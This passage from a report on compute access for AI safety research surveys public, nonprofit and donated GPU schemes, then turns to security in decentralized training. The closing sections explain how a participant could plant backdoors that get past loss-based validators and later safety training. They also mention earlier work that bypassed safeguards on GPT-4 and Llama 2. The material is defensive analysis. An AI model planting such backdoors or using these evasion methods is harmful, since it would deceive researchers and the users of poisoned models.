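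The hardware has improved since then. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100s and GH200s. A GH200 combines a GPU like the H100 with an ordinary processor. The largest systems are Vista in Texas, with 608 of these chips, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. At about the same time, OpenAI had the equivalent of almost 1,300 times as many H100s as the five systems combined.

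Applicants write up to three pages about their project and the computing it needs. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful ones to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months, and successful ones wait another one to three weeks for an account. They have 12 months to use their computing time and must make their results public. For a first test, a "start-up" project offers up to three months on one system, and reviewers decide within two weeks.

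NAIRR has no standard award, but its capacity sets a rough limit on the average one. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*), or about 360 a year. If those 360 had the 1,360 newest GPUs to themselves all year, each would get an average of about 33,000 GPU-hours. The true average on these machines is probably much lower, because scientists outside NAIRR use them too.

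Some companies also donate GPU time. The cloud provider Voltage Park pledged a million H100-hours, as it announced in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. According to a summary by the news site AInauten, Nvidia offered projects at least four eight-GPU servers for at least a month, which comes to a minimum of about 23,000 GPU-hours. But by January 2026, the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause".

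OpenAI and Anthropic donate access to their models, which could help pay for evaluations. But every provider has a representative on the matching committee, and applicants can hide their proposals from the companies only if they ask solely for government-funded resources. A group that wanted to use OpenAI's donated access to look for faults in OpenAI's models might therefore have to show the company its plan first.

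### New American money, but not for GPUs

In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations center for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin, for $35 million over five years. The operations center will run a single application portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organizations that provide machines. The award does not pay for research or hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

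NSF's $100 million program of state and regional hubs doesn't buy computers either. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) invites groups of universities, companies, charities and state governments to raise the money for machines themselves. NSF then pays for technical staff, training and coordination. It expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million, each lasting five years, with no more than one per state or region. The first deadline was November 4, 2026.

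The hubs could still add a good deal of computing. NSF says Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support them. A university that already has money for a cluster may also find it easier to share the cluster if NSF pays the staff. But how much computing the hubs add will depend on local donors, and states that can't raise the money will get nothing. Applicants must also show that the machines will be available for the full five years, which may rule out short-term gifts of cloud time.

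NSF presents the NAIRR pilot's more than 800 research projects as evidence of demand, but its announcement does not include the number of requests NSF turned down, so it is hard to tell how far NAIRR falls short of what researchers need.

### Safety projects in NAIRR

The NAIRR Pilot's initial call for proposals prioritized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" over projects in health care, the environment and education. The safety topics included interpretability, testing, resistance to attacks and ways to assure that models meet safety guarantees.

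By January 2026, one of NAIRR's six focus areas combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery. The other five included automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and student training. Interpretability projects are still eligible, and the operations center lists interpretability among NAIRR's goals, but these projects no longer have priority over most others.

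Neither NSF nor the San Diego center says how much of the pilot's computing went to safety. The first 35 projects ranged from language model safety to identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Projects featured by the NAIRR Pilot include a study of security problems in models that write code and one on decentralized training over large, changing networks.

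Hubble, a set of models for studying how language models memorize their training text, shows what a large award can support. A team from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute built it, and NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* credits the pilot with making it possible. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They form four pairs, with one model in each pair trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text plus passages the team inserted. By the compute rule, the set took about 60,000 H100-hours. A safety group could use the same design to study the effect of stories about scheming AI systems.

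### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has fewer systems but a much larger main machine. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 GH200s, four times as many chips as the five newest NAIRR systems combined. Running nonstop, it would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The second machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR) was Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the OECD's entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). In October 2026, Zenith, which Cambridge built with AMD and Dell, replaced Dawn in the application system.

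UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, offers several ways to get supercomputer time. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the easiest, called Gateway, which gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. Staff check whether each application proposes a new use of AI, would produce useful outputs and supports government priorities. They sort applications into three tiers and draw lots when there isn't enough computing time for everyone, favoring people who have not used the machines before. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying.

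Small and medium-sized companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through another route, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered much more, from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. It had 8 million GPU-hours to award in total, equal to two months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Applicants reviewed each other's proposals, and the first projects could start about five weeks after the July deadline.

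In November 2026, the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase by the consulting firm London Economics. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects and that capacity had been enough to meet demand. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to innovations, new products or new services, and most thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The survey covered only users, so it left out people who had applied unsuccessfully or had never applied.

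The evaluation also found early signs that capacity was limiting use, particularly because of new allocations to start-ups. These come through Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in British AI companies and gives them computing time. In three months, the fund received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That total probably overstates what applicants need, because computing time is free of charge and they have little reason to ask for less than they might use. Still, Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even with no other users.

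Isambard-AI supported AI safety research in its first year, along with work in health care and climate science, according to Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs*. It supported 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users that year, but the article's summary does not give a figure for AI safety.

### What an allocation buys

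The table applies two British awards to experiments from earlier sections, treating a GH200 as equal to an H100:

| Experiment | GPU-hours each | Number in a Gateway award (10,000) | Number in the largest open access award (1.4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model | 0.5 | 19,000 | 2.6 million |
| Patch all 126 layers of Llama 3 405B for 5,000 statements | 9 | 1,100 | 150,000 |
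| Modest reinforcement learning run, 32 billion parameters | 61 | 160 | 23,000 |
| Pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 110 | 90 | 13,000 |
| Full-size dictionary for one layer of Llama 3 405B | 7,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Pretrain two 8-billion-parameter models for comparison | 14,000 | 0 | 98 |
| Dictionaries on the scale of Gemma Scope | 58,000 | 0 | 24 |
| Pretrain a model like Covenant-72B | 450,000 | 0 | 3 |

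These are ideal figures, since real projects lose much of their time to failed runs and slow software. Even if a project wasted nine-tenths of its hours, a Gateway award would cover more than a hundred patching experiments on a very large model. It would also have covered all 40 of Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tuning runs.

A Gateway award is enough to run only four or five GPUs continuously for three months, and renting the same time at $3 per GPU-hour would cost $30,000. The larger benefit is the ability to use many GPUs together for a short time. Isambard-AI's chips have 96 GB of memory each, so 16 of them can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4-bit precision. The award would keep that model running for 26 days, so it could not support a permanent service like NDIF.

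The three-month limit is another difficulty, because UKRI does not postpone start dates after making an award and extends projects only in exceptional circumstances. A team that spends two months adapting its code has one month left for research. Projects that have used over 90 percent of their time can ask once for another 50 percent, which helps a team whose experiment is going well.

### Europe, California and Canada

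The European Union's AI Factories are public supercomputing centers with staff who help companies and researchers use AI. By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 of them. European companies could apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours as beginners, up to 50,000 through a fast route, or more for large projects. Scientists applied through separate calls. An award of 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 80 of the reinforcement learning runs in the table. The program mainly aims to help European industry catch up in AI, so a safety group has to fit into a scheme with other aims.

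California has a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute, whose stated purpose includes safety. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, called for a group of experts to design it and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature funded the work. Canada committed C$2 billion to AI computing in 2024, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. Much of the rest was for commercial data centers and for helping smaller companies buy computing time.

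### Researchers without an institution

All these schemes give time to organizations or their staff. The leader of a Gateway project needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, and every team member needs an official work email address. In the open access call, the leader of a university project had to be a lecturer or the equivalent, so doctoral students could not apply on their own. NAIRR requires all users to work through an eligible organization in the United States, and ALCF's *NAIRR Program* rules out requests from Gmail addresses.

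This excludes many people who contribute to AI safety research: those between jobs, members of online collectives and anyone in a country without such a scheme. An outsider can join a university's project only after getting a formal position, such as a visiting post, because the rules apply to the whole team.

The operators have good reasons for these rules. Someone has to be responsible if a user attacks other computers or mines cryptocurrency, and safety experiments can themselves be dangerous, for example when researchers remove a model's safeguards or test its hacking skills. But NAIRR says that an academic or nonprofit organization's size and type don't affect its access, and UKRI accepted independent research organizations in an earlier program. Researchers can therefore solve much of the problem by forming or joining a nonprofit, which is easier than building a cluster.

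Small British nonprofits may have to cover part of a project's cost themselves. If a non-academic organization carries out a feasibility study or industrial research, the free computing can make up at most 70 percent of the project's total cost. At $3 per GPU-hour, a full Gateway award is worth $30,000, so the organization would have to contribute about $13,000. Staff training and software development count toward that contribution, so a group with a paid researcher could probably meet the requirement without finding new money.

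### Competition from scientists and start-ups

Safety projects compete with work whose benefits are easier to explain. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes how University of Michigan researchers have used NAIRR to look for better energy-storage materials. Britain's open access call gave priority to medicine, fusion energy, materials, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The list did not include AI safety, although a new interpretability method might have qualified as AI for scientific discovery, which included new algorithms and software tools.

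Start-ups are the fastest-growing source of competition for computing time in Britain. Those that applied to Sovereign AI asked for an average of about 335,000 GPU-hours each, over 30 times a full Gateway award. The government doubled the computing time for these companies in June 2026, and Gateway staff limit new awards according to how busy the machines are. If start-ups fill Isambard-AI, academic applicants are likely to wait longer or lose the draw more often.

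However, safety research needs only a small share of these machines. A hundred safety projects with full Gateway awards would use a million GPU-hours, or about 2 percent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Gateway's suggested topics include algorithms that resist attacks and explain their decisions, so many of these projects would fit under the current rules. The government also plans to expand AIRR to 20 times its early-2025 capacity by 2030. More capacity may attract more applicants, but reserving even 2 percent for safety research would protect it while taking very little computing time from other users.

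The lottery is a more serious problem for long projects. Because Gateway favors newcomers, a group that has found something interesting is less likely to get a second award to follow it up. The open access route suits such a group better, but its minimum request is 50,000 GPU-hours, far more than most experiments in the table need.

### Dependence on government priorities

Governments lend these machines to advance their own aims, which can change. NAIRR began under President Biden with safety as its main theme. The current administration wants AI to speed up scientific discovery, which is the purpose of the White House's Genesis Mission. The deputy director of the San Diego center told Bruch that the new operations center is aligned with that mission. UKRI asks Gateway applicants to explain how their work supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities.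 In the open access call, it also reserved the right to pause projects if an urgent national need arose.

A government that changes its priorities can cut off future computing time, but it can't take back open-weight models or published results. NAIRR also requires results to be public, whereas Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's published assessment. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, a research agency does not sell the models that safety researchers criticize. Governments can also decide to spend more on safety, as the UK does through AISI's Alignment Project.

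Relying on a company instead raises similar concerns. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years to study the safety of AI agents. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would be about 17 million GPU-hours a year, twice the budget of the whole open access call, although Nvidia may value its computing differently. The computing time will go to Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, so it does little for researchers elsewhere.

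Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warns that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools may produce benchmarks that "reflect that stack" (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). He wants the government to insist on open publication and to link the work to Britain's own program of AI evaluations. His concern is reasonable for tests of Nvidia's own agent software, but it matters less for research on open-weight models, because other groups can rerun a published experiment on different machines.

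## How much do nonprofit and donated clusters offer?

A charity that pays for a cluster can reserve it for AI safety, so applicants don't have to compete with chemists and start-ups. Other donors give one project enough GPUs to train a large model, or give researchers money to rent them.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety lends GPUs to safety researchers free of charge. Its *compute cluster* page listed 256 Nvidia A100s and a team to help users. Its later documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 80 A100s in ten servers rented from Oracle. An A100 has about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of its successor, the H100, so 80 of them can do roughly the work of 25 H100s.

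The ten servers have 6,400 GB of GPU memory in total, so a few people working on models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could occupy most of the cluster.

Approved projects get generous terms. Under the *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, staff approve each project in advance, and its leader can then add up to four collaborators. Most projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. Projects run for one or two four-month periods and can apply for an extension, whereas Britain's Gateway awards end after three months. People in training programs and other early-career researchers can get access to a smaller part of the cluster.

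A job normally has to finish within 48 hours, and the scheduling software gives low priority to jobs that need many GPUs. The modest reinforcement learning run from earlier sections would take about a day on one server. But collecting activations for a full-size dictionary of Llama 3 405B would occupy all 80 GPUs for ten days, so researchers would need special permission.

The center does not support work that makes models generally more capable, even if they become safer as a result. This rule follows from its own finding, described in Center for AI Safety (2024), that scores on many supposed safety tests rise with a model's general abilities and training compute. Companies have commercial reasons to improve those abilities anyway, so the rule directs scarce GPUs to work that might not otherwise happen. Staff must still decide difficult cases, such as a project to make a model's reasoning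 more reliable.

Most outsiders cannot apply. The center's *compute cluster* page limits new outside applications to researchers who already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

### Papers per GPU

By December 2024, the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which other papers had cited more than 4,000 times. That is 0.4 papers for each of 256 GPUs, or 1.4 for each of 80. The 77 papers from 2024 allow a more useful estimate, because they cover a known period. If every GPU ran all year, the computing time per paper was:

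with 256 GPUs: 256 × 8,760 hours / 77 ≈ 29,000 A100-hours

with 80 GPUs: 80 × 8,760 hours / 77 ≈ 9,100 A100-hours

These equal about 9,200 and 2,900 H100-hours. Even the larger amount is less than one full Gateway award and would cost about $28,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Safety researchers can evidently produce many papers with modest hardware. But another 100 GPUs would not necessarily yield another 30 papers, since a paper also needs people and ideas, and some of the teams probably used other machines. This ratio of papers to GPUs also can't tell us how much computing the most valuable safety research would need, because researchers who wanted a thousand GPUs for a month had no reason to apply to this cluster.

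Some of the papers mattered well beyond the field. One team developed an automated attack on small open-weight models and found that it also bypassed the safeguards of closed ones, including GPT-4. Another team fine-tuned Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, reducing its refusals of harmful requests to below 1 percent. Members of NDIF's team also used the cluster for interpretability research.

### Money for one lab or one person

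Some donors pay for a particular group's machines instead. One is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022), Hofvarpnir Studios received $1.44 million over three years to build and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI could also use it.

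*UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes a grant of $2.59 million over three years, made directly to the university, for Steinhardt's lab to buy compute. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would keep about 33 H100s running for all three years, which is more computing power than the Center for AI Safety's 80 A100s provide. The lab's members can start experiments without asking an outside committee, but the grant doesn't help researchers who don't work with them.

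The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, accepts applications from individuals as well as organizations, so it is one of the few options for people whom the national clouds exclude. It runs two shared workspaces, called Nodes, for people working on AI, science and safety. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* invited proposals, due by October 31, 2026, for small clusters that people can own and run themselves. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and the institute reviews applications in about three months.

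Grantees must publish their code, data and results, and Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a Node in person. It also favors designs that others can copy, including ones that earn money by selling idle GPU time. The call therefore suits someone who wants to build better shared infrastructure more than someone who just needs GPUs for an experiment. At $3 per GPU-hour, even $100,000 would rent fewer than four H100s for a year.

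### Marin's 535-billion-parameter model

The largest gift went to Marin, a project that trains language models in public. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its staff. Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori were providing the computing power through their foundation.

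The team got 768 GB200 chips on July 15, 2026 and began training in August. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. By the compute rule, this took:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

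That is more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet. The same work on rented H100s would cost about $7 million under the assumptions used for Covenant-72B.

Marin's larger number of GPUs explains most of the difference. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that its GPUs reached 21.5 percent of their peak speed, and Covenant-72B's figures imply about 20 percent for the GPUs whose updates it used. But Marin had nearly six times as many GPUs, and the fast connections between them also allowed a much larger model. Training 535 billion parameters at 16 bytes each takes about 8,600 GB of memory. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold a full copy of the model on its own, and a server with eight B200s has less than a fifth of the memory that a 535-billion-parameter model would need.

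Marin publishes its code, data recipe, training logs and checkpoints. Before the run started, the team also used runs 300 times smaller to forecast how well the model would predict Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, and published the forecast. Two earlier mixture-of-experts models had finished within 1 percent of their targets. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) wrote in early September that the new run was matching predictions.

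The team changed the data mixture during the run, so safety researchers can use the checkpoints to see whether a behavior such as evaluation awareness appeared just after a change. The data also included examples of agent tasks, which matter for many safety questions. At 8 bits, each checkpoint takes about 535 GB and fits on a server with eight H100s.

Snowball, a smaller Marin model, suggests how good the new one may become. It has 67 billion parameters and took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a quarter of Covenant-72B's compute. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size on the project's own tests. Covenant-72B, by comparison, roughly matched a model from 2023.

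Feuer also explains that more GPUs may not close the remaining gap, because there is little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning and other young AI companies buy private datasets. Marin also needed more people. One person usually kept its 32-billion-parameter model running in 2025, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Hall recalls that one person was not enough once training became unstable, and the project now has ten full-time staff. A safety nonprofit that received 768 GPUs would have to hire a similar team before it could use them well.

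### Other open models and university clusters

EleutherAI had earlier used donated GPUs to support safety research. In 2023, it released Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on GPUs from Stability AI. EleutherAI trained all the models on public data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. The study of circuits by Curt Tigges and colleagues depended on these checkpoints.

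The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, now does similar work with larger models. Outside researchers used its Olmo 3 checkpoints to track when evaluation awareness appeared. In 2025, the U.S. National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed a total of $152 million to the institute's open models. Pythia and Olmo both spared safety researchers the cost of pretraining, though neither is primarily a safety project.

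Some universities share or build their own clusters. Empire AI, a consortium of universities in New York State, runs machines in Buffalo with state and private money. Safety researchers at member universities can apply to use them, as can researchers in many other fields.

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, announced an expansion to 1,144 GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 H200s, a scale it calls rare for a research community of its size. Its rules for the cluster (Kempner Institute, 2024) limit use to research directly related to its mission and require users to share their work freely for academic use. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) reports that one team there used 192 H100s together to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Several universities thus have far more hardware than the Center for AI Safety, and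 a safety researcher's access to computing may depend more on their employer than on the size of any charity's cluster.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund research worldwide on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers include the British and Canadian governments, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) of the project's total funding of more than £27 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

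Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million and can also get computing and expert advice. When the fund opened, Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits to provide the computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than the 80-GPU cluster can supply in three years. A £1 million grant, if a team could spend it all on GPUs, would buy about 450,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat Covenant-72B's training.

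Many of the projects don't need that much computing. The fund supports work in subjects including game theory, cognitive science and the mathematics of computation, where salaries usually cost more than computing. Optional compute suits these researchers better than a grant of GPU-hours, because they can spend the money on people and request machines only when they have something to test.

### Can research be independent of its donors?

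OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. The money funds more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed, and a government body makes the funding decisions. This is a strong safeguard against a donor choosing researchers who are friendly to it.

It offers less protection against influence on the field. OpenAI argues that its own staff are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can explore theory and unusual ideas. This division of labor is sensible, but if outsiders accepted it, OpenAI's staff would do most of the research on OpenAI's models. The AI Security Institute also depends on OpenAI for early access to new models, so it now has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

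Chip makers have different interests. Nvidia profits when anyone trains large models, so it has little reason to hide a fault in a particular chatbot. It has more reason to dislike research that supports limits on training. It also benefits when researchers write software for its chips. Marin had trained its earlier models on Google's own chips, donated by Google, so its staff had to move their entire training system to Nvidia's chips to use the new gift.

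The gift's deadline also influenced the research. Dial writes that the team wanted the best model it could get by December, so each week it weighed improving training speed further against starting at once. The team gave more weight to a design's speed on the donated hardware than to how efficiently it learned. These are ordinary engineering compromises, and readers can see them because Marin published them. Public logs and a forecast made in advance would also make it difficult for a donor to suppress a disappointing result.

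The Center for AI Safety asks users to state in their papers that the opinions are their own and not necessarily those of its sponsors. The papers on GPT-4 and Llama 2 are better evidence of independence than this disclaimer, since they exposed weaknesses in powerful companies' products. But the center has its own political aims. Its sister organization co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so a researcher might hesitate to propose a project that could undermine the case for such laws.

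A group that depends on one donor may avoid conclusions that could endanger its next grant, even if the donor never interferes. Money from several donors reduces this pressure, as does a gift that covers the whole project from the start.

### Buying, renting or using credits

A safety group renting a server with eight H100s for a year with its own money would need about 70,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $210,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Voltage Park, a cloud company that a nonprofit set up to widen access to GPUs, first offered H100s to startups and researchers for $1.89 an hour, according to *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*. Sacra's *Nonprofit-backed Voltage Park pricing edge* gives a later starting price of $1.99, or about $139,000 a year for the same server.

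Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reports that Voltage Park's owner paid about $500 million for 24,000 H100s. That is about $21,000 each, or $167,000 for eight, but a small group cannot buy in bulk. The table's assumed costs are $250,000 for a complete server and $35,000 a year for electricity, space and repairs. They exclude staff time and the server's resale value.

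| Option | First year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a server | $285,000 | $355,000 |
| Rent at $3 per GPU-hour | $210,000 | $631,000 |
| Rent at $1.99 per GPU-hour | $139,000 | $418,000 |
| Rent at $3, with $100,000 in credits | $110,000 | $531,000 |

Under these assumptions, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 17 months if renting costs $3 per GPU-hour, and after 29 months if it costs $1.99. For a group that can rent by the hour at $3, buying saves money over three years only if the group uses the server more than 56 percent of the time. At $1.99, it would have to use the server more than 85 percent of the time. AI agents that run experiments overnight could make such heavy use realistic for a small team.

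Credits are the cheapest option while they last. The cloud company Fluidstack advertises up to $100,000 in credits for H100s and similar GPUs, which would cover nearly six months of the server at $3 per GPU-hour. The offer is for start-ups, though, so a nonprofit may not qualify. Credits also tie a group to one provider, and when they run out, the group has to find new money or move its work.

Foresight objects to renting because prices are rising and a provider could give its capacity to someone else. Owning a server avoids both problems, but the server's memory is fixed. For the price of renting eight GPUs all year, a group could rent 24 for four months, and 24 are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits.

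## What security risks does decentralization add?

A group that uses an open network often doesn't know who controls the machines, as it would if it bought a server or won time on a national supercomputer. A stranger could corrupt the model, collect payment for work they never did, or copy the research. Governments may also find it harder to see who is training powerful models.

### How participants can harm a shared run

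Simply averaging participants' updates gives each participant a lot of control over the model. If one of 20 participants sends an update 1,000 times the normal size, whether deliberately or because of a broken machine, that update alone moves the model 50 times as far as a normal round would.

In a training run that pays contributors, someone can cheat by copying another contributor's update, or by registering one machine under several names to collect several rewards. Posing as many participants, known as a Sybil attack, also weakens any defense based on majority votes, because one person may control most of the votes.

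A backdoor is the hardest fault to notice. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then does what the attacker wanted. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by manipulating the part of the training they run. This could seriously mislead safety researchers, who might mistake the planted behavior for a natural result of training.

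### How Gauntlet checked Covenant-72B's contributors

In Covenant-72B's open run, a system called Gauntlet chose which updates to use. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A program called a validator checks the updates.

The validator starts with quick checks on many participants. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the participant's copy of the model must be current. To show that their copies were current, participants in the earlier run sent two numbers from each block of weights, which the validator compared with its own copy. A copy more than about three training steps out of date failed. Each failure multiplied part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five in a row reduced that part to 24 percent of its previous value.

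The main test measures whether an update improves the model:

loss score = loss before the update − loss after a small step in the update's direction

An update that lowers the loss gets a positive score. The validator tests updates on small samples of text, so scores vary a lot from round to round. It also has time to test only some participants each round, five in the earlier run. It therefore ranks participants against each other and keeps a long-term rating for each, similar to a chess rating.

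A copied update would pass this test. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant a selection of text for each round, then checks whether the update helps more on that text than on other text:

record ← γ × record + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if it improved less)

The factor γ determines how much past rounds count. Participants who train on their assigned text usually get +1, so their record rises. Someone who copies another participant's update gets +1 and −1 about equally often, because that participant trained on different text, so the copier's record stays near zero. The final score is the rating multiplied by the record, so copying earns very little.

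The earlier version also discouraged people from splitting their hardware among several accounts. It subtracted the lowest score from each account's score and squared the result before dividing up the rewards. If ten GPUs scored 10 points above the lowest score together, but only 1 point above it each when working alone, one joint account would earn 100 shares, while ten separate accounts would earn only 10 in total.

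Finally, the network averages only the best-scoring updates. Lidin and colleagues used at most 20 per round for Covenant-72B and scaled each one relative to the median size. The oversized update in the example above would shrink to about normal size and count for a twentieth of the average.

These checks kept training effective enough that the 1.2-billion-parameter model scored within half a point of an ordinarily trained model on three standard tests, although it may have trained on more text. In simulations, the rating system gave a higher rating to a participant who processed twice as much text and a lower rating to one who had fallen behind. The simulations did not include anyone trying to plant a backdoor.

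Gauntlet also makes it expensive for one attacker to pose as many participants. An attacker would have needed 11 servers doing real training to supply 11 of the 20 updates in every round of Covenant-72B. Renting them for 91 days at the price assumed earlier would have cost about $770,000, although the rewards would have paid some of it back. A network that trains small adapters has much less protection, because each false participant needs only one cheap GPU.

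### What a loss test misses

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile participant might escape detection, or do damage with a single bad update before the score drops. Limiting the size of updates reduces that damage, but it doesn't help against a backdoor that hardly changes the average loss.

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one text out of ten million, and the backdoor raises the loss on those texts by 10, a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.000001, far less than the normal variation between samples, and a small test sample would almost certainly contain no text with the trigger. The update that adds the backdoor could also improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and so receive a high score.

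Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without a full copy of the model. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model split into four stages, one of which the attacker controlled. The model then complied with 94 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 20 percent after normal fine-tuning. The attack hardly changed the model's loss on the fine-tuning task. The backdoor still worked for about 60 percent of harmful requests after the team trained the finished model to refuse them. A larger model might respond differently, but the experiment shows that neither a normal loss nor later safety training proves that a model has no backdoor.

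### Robust averaging and tests of behavior

A network can combine participants' updates with a method that is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. If five participants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1,000 to a weight, the mean is about 201 but the median is 1.0. Other methods discard the highest and lowest values or choose the update closest to its neighbors. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that attackers can get around such methods, and that an honest participant may be an outlier because they have seen information that others haven't. In a shared training run, for example, that participant could be the only one with text in a rare language.

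The median also works poorly with compressed updates. Covenant-72B's participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries. An entry's median would be zero unless at least half of the participants sent it, so the network would discard most of the training.

Participants can also test how a model behaves before they accept it, but an early test can miss a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studied 16 participants who exchanged adapters with their neighbors. One participant had planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. Averaging spread the backdoor to participants who had never trained on poisoned data. Without a defense, the models of the attacker's neighbors refused 48 to 63 percent of triggered requests on average. In one setting, refusals stayed near normal for twelve rounds before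 rising sharply.

In the team's defense, called CHORUS, each recipient shows an incoming adapter an example of a refusal and counts how often the adapter imitates it. Backdoored adapters do this much more often. Recipients share their results and reject the adapter if most find a problem. A second test checks whether the adapter has memorized refusal sentences. On their own, the two tests missed 10 and 8 percent of the attacker's updates, but together they caught all of them. The defense reduced the neighbors' average refusal rate to at most 2.2 percent and rejected no more than 4.7 percent of honest adapters.

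CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbors are honest, and it tests only for refusals. Detecting a backdoor that made the model write insecure code would require another test, and the defenders would first have to think of that possibility.

When a model is split into stages, a faulty result passes directly to the next stage. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026) places trusted machines between the stages. These machines keep running averages of the numbers that pass through, compare each participant's results with the averages, and exclude participants who deviate badly or repeatedly. The Pluralis Research team used this method to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, with up to 176 machines.

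SENTINEL caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. The team argues that attacks too weak to detect have little effect on how well the model learns. That is a good answer to sabotage but not to backdoors, which can be dangerous even if the model learns its task perfectly. The method also needs honest operators for the first and last stages and an honest majority in every other stage.

### Recomputation and trusted hardware

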